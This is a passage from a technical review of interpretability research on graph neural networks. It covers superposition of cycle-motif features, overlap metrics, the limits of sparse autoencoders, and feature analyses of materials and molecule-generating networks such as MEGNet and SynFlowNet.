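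Magister and Liò also tested a GAT, and the result shows that a completeness score can be misleading on its own. Attention weights add up to one, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so a GAT can't tell nodes apart when they all start with the same attributes. Its completeness on BA-Grid was still 71%, which is what always guessing "grid" would give.

On BA-Shapes, the pure version reached 98.7% accuracy but only 84.6% completeness, even though its layers pass on nothing but concept vectors. This is probably because the classifier uses the graded values in those vectors, while completeness is measured after rounding them to zeros and ones. If so, the network was relying on information that is lost when those vectors are reduced to a single concept label.

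The full version also relied on concepts less than its design suggests. On four of the five node-labelling tasks, the learned $\eta$ stayed below 0.5, which gives the ordinary embeddings more weight than the concepts. The attention weights also need careful interpretation, because weights that look sensible can have little effect on the message. At one house node in BA-Shapes, a pure CGC layer gave attention of 0.48 and 0.34 to the two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to the neighbour in the base graph, but $\gamma$ in that layer was 0.10.

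The design does provide a set of concepts at every layer. In the three-layer network for Mutagenicity, Magister and Liò found a concept for NO₂ groups at the second layer but not at the third, perhaps because each node by then combined information from so much of the molecule that a group of three atoms no longer stood out. By default, GCExplainer uses only the last round of message passing, so it could miss a concept like this.

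## Small networks trained to detect cycles

In a 2026 workshop paper, Pertl and colleagues trained networks on a task with four kinds of motif, two more than Grid-House has. Some of the networks reached perfect test accuracy, so the researchers could examine how a working GNN arranges several motifs in one embedding.

They chose the patterns to look for in advance, found a direction for each with linear probes and class averages, and measured the angles between the directions. Because they didn't train a sparse autoencoder, the results can't show what a dictionary would learn from these networks. The results do give some idea of how the task would look, since a dictionary has to separate the same patterns without labels.

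### Two artificial datasets

The first dataset, PAIRWISE, consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types with probability 0.9 and is blank otherwise. Each type has a label, which is on if two neighbouring nodes both have that type. Each label is on in roughly 6% of chains. All chains have the same shape, so only the node types matter.

In the second dataset, CONJUNCTION, the labels depend only on the shapes of the cycles, which are triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. Label A is on if a graph has at least one triangle and one hexagon, and label B is on if it has at least one square and one pentagon. The graphs are split equally among those with only label A, only label B, both and neither. Graphs with neither label also contain two kinds of cycle, but a pair that sets neither label, such as triangles and squares. Each kind of cycle present in a graph occurs one to nine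 times.

The cycles share no nodes. Short side paths and bridges to other cycles connect to each cycle at a single node, its anchor. Each node's only attribute is its degree, the number of neighbours it has. The degree is 2 for every node on a cycle except the anchor, which has a degree of at least 3.

Pertl and colleagues get a feature's direction for a concept such as "inside a triangle" by training a probe on the node embeddings from the last round of message passing and scaling the probe's weights to length one. For concepts about the whole graph, such as "has a triangle", they train the probe on pooled embeddings instead. For the labels in PAIRWISE, they also use centroids. A label's centroid is the average pooled embedding of all graphs that have only that label.

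A probe's direction differs somewhat from the direction a dictionary learns. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8 between them. A probe that responds only to the first feature has to point along (0.6, −0.8), and one that responds only to the second has to point along (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is −0.8, which has the same size but the opposite sign, so for a pair of features it makes sense to compare absolute values. With more features, the absolute values match only approximately.

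### Three measures of overlap

The effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of directions really uses. Stack the $k$ directions as the rows of a matrix, and let $\sigma_i$ be its singular values, which measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Then

$$\text{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

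The superposition index is the number of features per effective dimension, $\text{SI} = k / \text{EffRank}$.

If four motif directions are all perpendicular, the singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4 and the index is 1. If triangle and square share one direction, and pentagon and hexagon share another perpendicular to it, there are two equal singular values and two zeros, so the effective rank and the index are both 2. If the directions within each pair instead differ slightly, with a cosine of 0.9, the singular values are about 1.38, 1.38, 0.32 and 0.32. The effective rank is then 3.24, and the index is only 1.24 even though the directions in each pair nearly coincide.

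Welch-normalised overlap (WNO) is about angles. Let $r$ be the effective rank rounded up, and $\overline{\cos^2}$ the average squared cosine over all pairs. Then

$$\text{WNO} = \frac{\overline{\cos^2} - \mu^2}{1/r - \mu^2}, \qquad \mu^2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\Big)$$

Random directions in $r$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/r$, so they score 1. The smallest possible average, $\mu^2$, scores 0. It comes from the Welch bound, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives from the fact that $k$ directions in $r$ dimensions cannot all be perpendicular if $k > r$. The red, green and blue directions from the earlier example reach the bound because every squared cosine is 1/4, which equals $\mu^2$ for three directions in a plane.

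| Four motif directions | Effective rank | SI | WNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular pairs, cosine 0.9 within each | 3.24 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Two perpendicular pairs, identical within each | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is the worst for a dictionary, yet its WNO is perfect. WNO compares the directions with the best arrangement in the dimensions they use, and two pairs of identical directions can be spread over two dimensions as evenly as possible. Neither index is therefore reliable on its own, and the pairwise cosines are more informative.

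### More width does not steadily reduce overlap

On PAIRWISE, Pertl and colleagues kept the first message-passing layer at width 16 and varied the width $d$ of the second. As $d$ grew, overlap first fell, then rose to a peak around $d = 16$, where the width matches the number of labels, and then fell again. This happened in all three designs (GCN, GIN and GAT), both before and after pooling, though the peak was usually smaller in the GAT.

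The proposed explanation is that a network can use extra width either to spread out the directions it already has or to add directions for labels it hasn't learned yet. At first it mostly spreads them out, around width 16 it mostly adds new ones, and when there are none left to add it mostly spreads them out again. The peak does tend to come where the number of learned concepts levels off and the test loss flattens. Part of the peak may come from how concepts are counted, because the indices include only concepts that pass a threshold, and one that barely passes can make the whole set look more crowded.

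At large widths, the centroids of the pooled embeddings overlapped almost as little as possible. The node-level directions often stayed at a WNO of around 1 or above, no better than random. This complicates the earlier point about pooling and sparsity, because directions in these networks were better separated after pooling even though a pooled vector contains more active features than a node vector.

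### How often motif directions coincide

For the cycle task, Pertl and colleagues trained GNNs with three message-passing layers of width 16, followed by pooling, a ReLU and one output for each label. They trained each design from 250 random starting points. For the GAT, they used a later variant, GATv2. Representing four motifs takes at most four dimensions, so the layers had 12 more than needed.

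The table gives the percentage of runs in which motif directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9.

| Design | Pooling | Nodes: at least one pair | Nodes: all pairs | Graphs: at least one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8 | 15.1 | 44.9 |
| GCN | max | 78.8 | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| GIN | mean | 44.4 | about 1 | 1.1 |
| GIN | max | 41.2 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| GAT | mean | 64.1 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GAT | max | 63.0 | 0.7 | 12.2 |

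The pairs that most often coincided at node level were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues say that most runs have a coinciding pair, but this holds only for the GCN and the GAT, not for the GIN. They attribute the ranking to how strongly each design mixes neighbours: a GCN smooths its inputs, a GAT can weight neighbours selectively, and a GIN has a small extra network after each sum that can separate directions.

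Many networks with strong overlap were still highly accurate. The task doesn't require a separate direction for every motif at every node, since the final layers can also use differences in strength and any remaining small differences in direction.

A concept counts as learned at an AUROC of 0.60, which is low enough that a probe responding equally to every kind of cycle would pass for "inside a triangle". Judging by how the graphs were generated, roughly a third of the nodes outside triangles are on no cycle, so such a probe would have an AUROC of about 0.67. Where all four directions coincide, Pertl and colleagues suspect a general feature for "cycleness". Some of the coinciding pairs could likewise be one feature that the probes found twice.

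### Mean, maximum and in between

Pertl and colleagues expected max pooling to reduce this sharing by pushing the motifs into different channels (positions in the vector). If triangles and hexagons used the same channel, a mean would add their contributions together, but a maximum would return only the larger, and the network could not tell whether both were present.

At node level, the figures fall for every design. The GCN's drop of nine percentage points is probably real, but the drops of three points in the GIN and one in the GAT are smaller than the sampling error for such a difference, which is about four points with 250 runs per row. At graph level, max pooling halved the overlap in the GCN but raised it in the GIN from 1.1% to 9.2%, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The overlap also rose slightly in the GAT. These increases don't follow from the argument about masking,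 and Pertl and colleagues don't discuss them.

They also tried pooling rules between the two, this time on PAIRWISE with 16 seeds. For positive values, the rule is

$$h = \Big(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{v} x_v^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

This is the mean when $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Four nodes with values 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 1 for $p = 1$, 1.58 for $p = 2$ and 2.52 for $p = 8$.

The outcome measure was the alignment index, which is a direction's largest coordinate divided by its length, averaged over features. A direction along a single channel scores 1, and one spread equally over $d$ channels scores $1/\sqrt{d}$. Alignment generally rose once $p$ exceeded 1. When the rule replaced the final pooling step, the rise was clearest in the pooled embeddings. When it replaced the sum over neighbours in the last message-passing layer, alignment rose in both the node and pooled embeddings,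 and the superposition index of the node embeddings fell.

Gradients partly explain this. A mean gives every node the same gradient, while the rule above gives each node a gradient proportional to $x_v^{p-1}$. With $p = 4$, a value of 3 gets 27 times the gradient of a value of 1, so channels that are already strong become stronger. Noise also contributes, because a maximum picks up random spikes, which can obscure a feature spread thinly over many channels but not one concentrated in a single channel.

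Alignment with channels helps people interpret a network neuron by neuron, but it does little for a dictionary, which can learn a direction at any angle. The angles *between* features matter more for a dictionary, and sharper pooling had a less consistent effect on those angles.

### Why triangles resemble squares

Pertl and colleagues use closed walks to explain why neighbouring cycle lengths are paired. A closed walk is a route along edges that ends where it started, and it may retrace its steps. On their account, message passing roughly computes a polynomial in the adjacency matrix $A$ (the table of which nodes are linked), and the entry $(A^k)_{vv}$ is the number of closed walks of length $k$ from node $v$. The detectors for the four motifs must all use the same counts, up to a length of about $2L + 1$ for $L$ layers, which is 7 here. Neighbouring lengths would therefore give similar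 results.

We can check this by counting closed walks from a node on a cycle with nothing attached:

| Cycle | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Square | 0 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Pentagon | 0 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Hexagon | 0 | 6 | 0 | 22 |

Triangles and squares are not especially alike. Walks of odd length can close only on odd cycles, which if anything would group triangles with pentagons. Counting every node as its own neighbour, as in a GCN, helps because a walk can then also stay in place. The number of closed walks of length 5 per node then falls from 81 for triangles to 61 for squares, 53 for pentagons and 51 for hexagons. This puts pentagons and hexagons close together, but squares are still closer to pentagons than to triangles.

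There is a more basic difficulty. Leaving out the nonlinear steps, three rounds of message passing compute

$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{3} A^k x\, w_k^\top$$

where $x$ is the column of node degrees and each $w_k$ is a learned vector. The highest power is 3, not 7, and the only closed walks of length 3 go around triangles. That would set triangles apart from everything else. Moreover, $A^k x$ adds up *all* walks from a node, wherever they end. This fits with *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, which links the node embeddings of some trained GNNs to the walks that start at a node, with no requirement that they return.

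Isolating the closed walks requires a different input from node degrees. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives every node a random +1 or −1, passes these numbers along for $k$ rounds and multiplies the result at each node by the node's own number. Walks that end at a different node cancel on average because the signs at their two ends are unrelated, which leaves only the closed walks. Degrees are not random, so they don't produce this cancellation. *Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also proves that a GNN can count closed paths from random input, in contrast to constant input.

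The way the graphs are built suggests a simpler explanation. Every node on a cycle except the anchor has degree 2, so a network can recognise the cycle's size only from a node's distance to the anchor in each direction. In a triangle, these distances are 1 and 2 for both of the other nodes. In a square, they are 1 and 3 for the nodes next to the anchor, and 2 and 2 for the node opposite. Three rounds of message passing are enough to reach the anchor from both sides in either shape. For a node next to the anchor, the distances are 1 and 4 in a pentagon and 1 and 5 in a hexagon. Three rounds cover only the shorter distance, so these two nodes get exactly the same embedding if their anchors have the same attachments.

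In a pentagon, two of the other four nodes are within reach of the anchor on both sides, and in a hexagon, one of the other five is. This would separate triangles and squares from pentagons and hexagons, which is the pattern Pertl and colleagues found. They tested neither explanation, but adding a fourth round or moving the side paths would be an easy way to do so.

The pattern changed after pooling. In the GIN with mean pooling, the triangle and hexagon directions lined up, while the square and pentagon directions pointed opposite ways. Pertl and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject graphs with only one of the two required motifs. However, every graph in the recipe has at least two kinds of cycle, and triangles and hexagons occur together in half of all graphs, compared with 31% for triangles and squares. A probe that detected only hexagons would have an AUROC of 0.73 for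 "has a triangle". This overlap could explain why the triangle and hexagon directions line up, but not why the square and pentagon directions are opposed, since squares and pentagons also occur together in half of all graphs.

### Rank collapse

Sometimes the pooled embeddings used fewer dimensions than the layer had. Pertl and colleagues count a dimension as used if its singular value, computed over all graphs, is at least one ten-thousandth of the largest. They call a run collapsed if it uses fewer dimensions than it has learned features. On PAIRWISE with width 16, some runs grew to use all 16 dimensions. In others the count stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of learned features. Occasionally a small singular value rose briefly and then fell again.

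One of the two proposed causes of dead channels is the ReLU. If a channel is negative for every graph, the ReLU sets it to zero everywhere, and that dimension is lost. Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, substantially reduced the number of dead channels in a comparison of 15 GIN runs.

The other cause is the loss. Early in training, the embedding for each class tends to align with that class's output weights, and the loss is lower when different classes point away from each other. For example, two classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a dot product of −1. Tilting the first into the unused dimension, to (0.8, 0.6), raises the dot product to −0.8, which increases the loss, so training pushes the vector back. The vector stays tilted only if the new dimension improves the network's predictions enough to offset this increase. At most $r + 1$ directions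 in $r$ dimensions can all be at obtuse angles to each other, which limits how many classes can point away from each other in this way.

Pertl and colleagues saw more collapse with narrow layers and with many features. This is weaker evidence about when collapse happens than it looks, because a layer of width 6 can't use more than 6 dimensions, so any run that learns 7 features counts as collapsed by definition. They also found that GINs collapse more than GCNs, which is more informative and fits the first cause, because their GCN has no ReLU after its last sum over neighbours.

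*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* proposes using rank, rather than the usual comparisons between neighbours, to measure oversmoothing, the tendency of node embeddings in deep GNNs to become alike. The collapse in the cycle-detection networks, by contrast, occurs across graphs and with only a few layers.

A dictionary can still work with few dimensions. As in the colour example, a sparse code can represent more features than there are dimensions, provided their directions are well spread.

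### Sparse codes for nearly parallel features

Suppose the triangle direction is (1, 0) and the square direction is (0.9, 0.44), so their cosine is 0.9. A single dictionary feature halfway between them reconstructs both kinds of node with a squared error of only 5%. Splitting it into two features would remove that error, but if the dictionary has too few features, using the extra one elsewhere will usually reduce the total error more.

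Even if triangles and squares each have their own feature, the encoder can't easily separate them. A triangle node of strength 1 has a dot product of 1 with the triangle direction and 0.9 with the square direction. No fixed cut-off works if strengths vary, since a triangle node of strength 1.2 has a dot product of 1.08 with the square direction. TopK with one active feature would select the right one, but only if there is little noise. An encoder can instead learn to use only the part in which the two directions differ, but this multiplies any noise by about 2.3, or by 7 if the cosine between the directions is 0.99.

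This is a known weakness of the method. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' recovery guarantees for random sets of active features assume directions with low overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same point about any single-pass encoder and propose matching pursuit instead, which picks the best-matching feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. Matching pursuit generally handles overlap better, but not in every case. If a vector contains both the triangle and the square feature at strength 1, as a pooled vector might, it returns 1.9 for one and 0.19 for the other, then stops.

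*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) tested a more extreme case, with 1,024 known features in 256 dimensions and a cosine of about 0.9 between every pair. A TopK SAE with 16 active features left 97.7% of its dictionary dead and explained 47% of the variance. The same kind of SAE worked well when the directions were independent. The GNNs had only a few coinciding pairs, so the problem should be milder, but any failure would probably be similar, with the SAE learning fewer distinct features than there are patterns.

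*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows on synthetic data that SAEs mix correlated features when the number of active features per input is set too low or too high. This could happen with the pooled embeddings in the cycle task, because triangles and hexagons often appear in the same graph.

The usual scores may not reveal this. Researchers who know the true directions often count one as recovered if some dictionary feature has a cosine of at least 0.90 with it. The halfway feature has a cosine of 0.97 with both triangle and square, so it would count as recovering both. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns of this problem. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, avoids it by requiring a separate match for each true feature. He trained 200 SAEs with a plain L1 penalty on 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. None recovered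 all of them, although every SAE rebuilt its inputs almost perfectly. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that a feature is active when it should be. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that 9% of the matches in a well-trained SAE, and up to 77% in a degraded one, were never active when the true feature was present.

The twelve spare dimensions didn't prevent the overlap because a network's use of extra width also depends on its inputs and its loss. Each node starts with a single number, so in the linear formula above the embeddings span at most four dimensions, however wide the layer is. The nonlinear steps can add more, but they can't separate nodes whose surroundings look identical. The loss depends only on the two labels of the whole graph, so it doesn't require separate motif directions at the nodes. Shi and colleagues describe further work in which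 random starting weights and regularisation left several features on one neuron even though each could have had its own.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish between features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together and features that share them because they are related. Triangles and squares fit both descriptions, since no node is in both and both are short cycles. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary feature that merges two concepts is an error only if the network itself represents them separately. If these GNNs have a single feature for short cycles, a dictionary that finds it is correct, and a wider dictionary won't produce a true triangle feature. If they have two nearly identical features, a wider dictionary might separate them. Probes trained on labels would give nearly parallel directions in both cases.

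## Crystals: features in a network that predicts formation energy

Researchers know roughly which features a network needs when its data contains planted motifs, but not when it is trained on real materials. Anyone who trains a dictionary on a materials network therefore also needs a way to find out what the dictionary's features mean. In *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (2025), d'Aquin and Klochko tried to automate that step for MEGNet, a GNN that predicts properties of materials. They compared MEGNet's own neurons, self-organising maps and SAEs as sources of candidate features.

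A crystal repeats a small box of atoms, called the unit cell, in every direction. Its graph has one node for each atom in the cell. Some edges lead to atoms in neighbouring copies of the cell, so a finite graph can represent an endless structure, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains. MEGNet has three message-passing blocks followed by output layers. Besides the vectors for atoms and bonds, it keeps one vector, called the global state, for the whole material. The version that d'Aquin and Klochko studied predicts formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. It came with a dataset of nearly 70,000 materials.

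### Averaging over the atoms

For layers that update atoms, d'Aquin and Klochko averaged the atoms' vectors, so each material had a single vector at each layer. Every feature they found therefore describes a whole material.

Averaging loses location and also hides how much the atoms differ. If one number in the embedding is 3 at one atom and 1 at another, the average is the same as if both were 2. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured this loss in another network for materials. They described each structure by its average embedding, then added the variance, the skewness and so on, up to the eighth statistic. Each added statistic contained information that the earlier ones lacked. The researchers expect the average to do better for pristine crystals, whose atoms have similar surroundings.

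Polymorphs, crystals with the same formula but different structures, are a harder case. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) compares the average embeddings of two forms of titanium dioxide in seven networks. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.95 in every network, and the direction of the small difference between them was inconsistent across networks. A dictionary trained on such averages could easily learn a lot about composition but little about structure.

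### Self-organising maps

A self-organising map is a grid of units, here five by five, in which each unit has a vector of the same length as the activations. For each input $x$, training finds the closest unit $b$, then moves every unit $i$ towards the input:

$$W_i' = W_i + \theta(b, i)\,\alpha\,(x - W_i)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The factor $\theta$ is 1 for the closest unit and falls with distance from that unit on the grid. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the input is (4, 2). If the closest unit is at (2, 0), it moves halfway to the input, to (3, 1). A neighbour at (0, 2) with $\theta = 0.5$ moves a quarter of the way, to (1, 2). Over many inputs, nearby units on the grid come to represent similar materials.

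Each unit is a prototype, like a centre in k-means, but d'Aquin and Klochko use a material's distance to every unit, which gives it 25 graded values instead of one label.

The 25 units may not be fully distinct from one another. The neighbourhood radius starts at 4, which covers most of the grid, and shrinks in steps of 0.00004. If it shrinks once per batch, as the learning rate does, it is still about 3.9 at the end of training, so each input updates most of the map throughout.

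### An SAE with a target for average activation

The SAE has a hidden layer three times as wide as its input. Its units use a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j \Big( \rho \log \frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho) \log \frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j} \Big)$$

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. The target is $\rho = 0.001$, and $\hat\rho_j$ is normally unit $j$'s average activation over many inputs. The term is zero when the average equals the target. Before multiplication by $\beta = 0.01$, an average of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.10, and an average of 0.5 gives about 0.69.

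A unit can have a low average activation without being sparse. One that varies between 0 and 0.002 across all materials meets the target just as well as one that is fully on for one material in a thousand. The decoder can make up for such small activations with long columns, and d'Aquin and Klochko don't mention a unit norm or any other constraint to prevent this. They also don't report the reconstruction error or how many units were active, so it's hard to tell how sparse the codes were. They do say that the SAEs were harder to train well than the maps and might improve with more tuning.

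### Decision trees over a knowledge graph

To interpret a unit, d'Aquin and Klochko take the 20 materials that give it the highest values and the 20 that give it the lowest. They look up all 40 in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A material links to its own properties, such as its number of atoms, and to its chemical elements, which have properties of their own. They follow at most two links from each material and average numerical values when a material has several elements.

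A decision tree then learns to separate the high materials from the low ones using these properties. With a depth of 1, it can use only one condition. For example, suppose the condition is "average electron affinity above 1", and 17 of the high materials and 4 of the low ones meet it. The tree then classifies 17 + 16 = 33 of the 40 materials correctly, an accuracy of 0.825. The accuracy measures how interpretable the unit is, and the condition is used as the unit's label.

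The table gives the average for the 16 best trees of depth 1 in each layer, from early to late.

| Layer of MEGNet | Neurons | Map | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, activation | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Block 2, atom update | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Block 2, global state | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| Block 3, atom update | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
| Block 3, global state | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
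| Output, first layer | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Output, later layer | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

Both methods score higher than the neurons in every layer, and the map scores higher than the SAE in all but the last. The averages over the seven layers are 0.77 for the neurons, 0.80 for the SAE and 0.84 for the map. d'Aquin and Klochko describe the map and the SAE as performing similarly and see the neurons' lower scores as support for both methods, but the SAE trails the map by about as much as it leads the neurons.

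### How much could be chance

d'Aquin and Klochko describe no held-out materials, so the trees were probably scored on the same 40 materials they learned from. One detail supports this. In a smaller demonstration on painters' biographies, a tree scored 92.5%, which is 37 out of 40 and isn't possible with a smaller test set.

A decision tree that can choose among many conditions will find one that separates the two groups fairly well even in noise. With 20 high and 20 low materials and 50 unrelated numerical properties, the best single threshold classifies about 74% of the materials correctly on average, and with 20 properties about 72%. The neurons scored 74% in four of the seven layers. Deeper trees fit noise even better, since a tree of depth 5 can split 40 materials into as many as 32 groups, so accuracy would rise with depth, as the study found, even if the properties were unrelated to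 the groups.

Picking the best 16 trees adds a further bias, which favors methods with more units. The narrowest layer has 16 neurons, all of which count toward the average. The map has 25 units in every layer, and the SAE has 48 in the narrowest. If all the trees were fitting noise, with 50 properties to choose from, the averages in that layer would be about 74% for neurons, 75% or 76% for the map and 77% for the SAE. This bias could account for much of the SAE's lead over the neurons. The map's lead over the SAE is probably real, because the bias favors the SAE.

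That lead may still not mean that the map's features are better. For a map unit, the two groups are the materials nearest to a prototype and those farthest from it, and both may be quite uniform. For an SAE unit that is almost always near zero, the 20 lowest materials are barely different from the many others with nearly equal activations, so the tree has to separate a possibly clear group from a largely arbitrary one. For all three methods, the 40 materials are also less than 0.1% of the dataset, and the test doesn't measure how the unit behaves on the rest.

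The study also lacks an untrained control, which would show how much the same trees can find in a network that has learned nothing.

### The properties the trees used

For each method and layer, d'Aquin and Klochko list the properties, usually three, that depth-1 trees used most often. Electron affinity, the energy change when an atom gains an electron, is listed for neurons in five layers and for the SAE in three. They consider it relevant because it relates intuitively to formation energy. For the map, the number of different elements is listed in four layers, and magnetisation is also listed often.

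Some of the other properties may be standing in for particular elements. An element's abundance in the Earth's crust is on the neurons' list in four layers, although it has no bearing on formation energy. Oxygen is the most abundant element in the crust, so the condition may just pick out oxides. Electron affinity could be another stand-in. Surprisingly, formation energy itself appears only on the map's list for the earliest layer, even though the output layers should follow the prediction most closely.

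Of the 21 entries for the SAE, 16 are properties of the elements, which depend only on the material's formula. None of the properties listed for any method describes a local arrangement of atoms, such as how many oxygens surround a metal atom. The trees can only use what the knowledge graph contains, so a unit that responded to such an arrangement would get a misleading label or a low score. d'Aquin and Klochko acknowledge that a low score can mean either a bad feature or an incomplete knowledge graph.

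### Embeddings of single atoms

Atom-level embeddings in similar networks do contain information about local structure. In *Global geometry of chemical graph neural network representations*, El-Samman, Husain and colleagues (2024) trained SchNet, an older GNN for molecules, to predict the energy of small organic molecules. They labelled the final 128-number embedding of every oxygen atom in 10,000 unseen molecules with one of 20 chemical environments, such as ether, ketone or primary alcohol.

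A linear classifier fitted to 7,500 of these molecules classified the oxygens in the other 2,500 with an error of about 0.03%. Distances between embeddings also made chemical sense. Going from methanol to ethanol moved the oxygen's embedding by 3.98, and each further carbon moved it less, down to 0.98 from butanol to pentanol. Six directions accounted for 75% of the variance, but 70 were needed to account for 99%.

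This result is much firmer than the one for MEGNet because it uses new molecules and labels that describe structure. However, the task may be easy for anything that encodes nearby atoms, since SOAP, a hand-designed description of an atom's surroundings, classified the oxygens perfectly with suitable settings. The classifier also learned from labels, which a dictionary would not have.

### Universal interatomic potentials

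Since MEGNet, much of the field has moved to universal interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of almost any arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) trained probes on two of them, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, using 154,875 crystals. They tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the data and compared them with probes given only the chemical formula.

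| Property | Formula only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.888 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Band gap | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Energy above hull | 0.296 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| Crystal system | 0.520 | 0.622 | 0.817 |

The first three rows give the share of variance explained, and the last gives the F1 score averaged over the classes. Energy above hull measures how unstable a material is compared with competing materials. Crystal system is the symmetry class of the unit cell. The formula predicts both badly because polymorphs share a formula, so the gains on these two properties are good evidence that the embeddings encode structure. A formula-only comparison would have been a useful check for MEGNet too, where most of the SAE's labels were about elements.

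Clustering didn't reveal this information. Materials with similar properties tended to be near each other but didn't form separate groups, and the clusters that Stepurko and Laulainen found hardly matched any property. This is a reason to prefer graded features over cluster labels for crystals.

Some of UMA-S's activations rotate when the crystal rotates. Including them raised the probe's crystal-system score to 0.897, but the score fell to 0.408 when the researchers rotated the crystals at random. The probe had been relying on the orientation in which the database stores each crystal. An SAE trained on the same activations could learn features for orientation, and a tree might then mislabel them as a property of the material.

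It's also uncertain whether features found in one potential would appear in another. Chorna and colleagues used a linear map to predict one network's atom embeddings from another's. The typical error among four potentials was 0.66, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, which leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained. Versions of one design trained on different data were closer, with an average error of 0.31. The training target only weakly constrains the embeddings, since a network could in principle encode the energy in one number and fill the others with something unrelated.

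Li and Walsh emphasise the networks' similarities. When they described each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms, the elements were arranged in much the same way across the seven potentials, although an atom's nearest neighbours often differed. Stepurko and Laulainen found that a linear probe trained on ORB-v3 lost at most 0.05 on any of nine properties when it was applied to UMA-S embeddings passed through a learned linear map. These results are compatible because a probe uses only the few directions that matter for its property, while the reconstruction error covers the whole embedding. Dictionaries for two potentials might therefore share features for familiar chemical properties but differ in most others.

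Nobody appears to have published an SAE for a universal interatomic potential as of late 2026. The closest work on sparsity is *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-promoting Fine-tuning* (Cho, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a potential to new materials by changing only some of its weights. It does not break the potential's activations into features.

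## Molecules: features in a network that designs drug candidates

d'Aquin and Klochko had neither an untrained control nor a comparison with simple chemical data. A study of SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug-like molecules, has both, and they changed its conclusions. Varshini, Ranasinghe and Tam, of Montai Therapeutics, first posted *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* in November 2025. At that point they took high probe scores as a sign that the network's embeddings encode chemistry in an organised way. In a much longer version from August 2026 they added the controls and withdrew that reading.

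### Building molecules from reactions

Many molecule generators propose structures that nobody can make. *SynFlowNet* (Cretu, Harris and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having a network assemble each molecule from purchasable building blocks using documented reactions, so every finished molecule comes with a synthesis route. The network starts by choosing one of 10,000 building blocks. At each later step it can stop, apply one of 13 reactions that transform a single molecule, or apply one of 92 reactions that join the molecule to a second building block, which it also chooses. A mask rules out reactions that don't fit the current molecule.

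SynFlowNet is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each molecule with a probability proportional to a reward, rather than searching only for the best one. In many experiments, Cretu and colleagues raised the reward to the power of 32, so a molecule with a reward of 0.9 was about 43 times as likely to be produced as one with a reward of 0.8. The Montai study uses QED (quantitative estimate of drug-likeness) as the reward. QED is a score from 0 to 1 that combines properties such as size, polarity and lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat).

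The network that makes these choices is a four-layer graph transformer, a GNN that relies on attention. It adds a node linked to every atom, so information can travel between any two atoms in two steps. After the last layer, pooling gives one embedding of 256 numbers, which small output networks turn into probabilities for the possible actions.

### Two autoencoders

Varshini and colleagues collected the pooled embeddings of 32,054 molecules and trained two kinds of autoencoder on them. The first has 128 units and an L1 penalty. It has fewer units than the embedding has dimensions, so it can't undo superposition, but it can still find directions that track simple properties. One unit correlated with molecular size (0.76), and two others correlated with polarity (−0.57 and 0.54). A small neural network given all 128 units as input explained 92% of the variance in polarity and 71% in size,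 but only 25% in drug-likeness.

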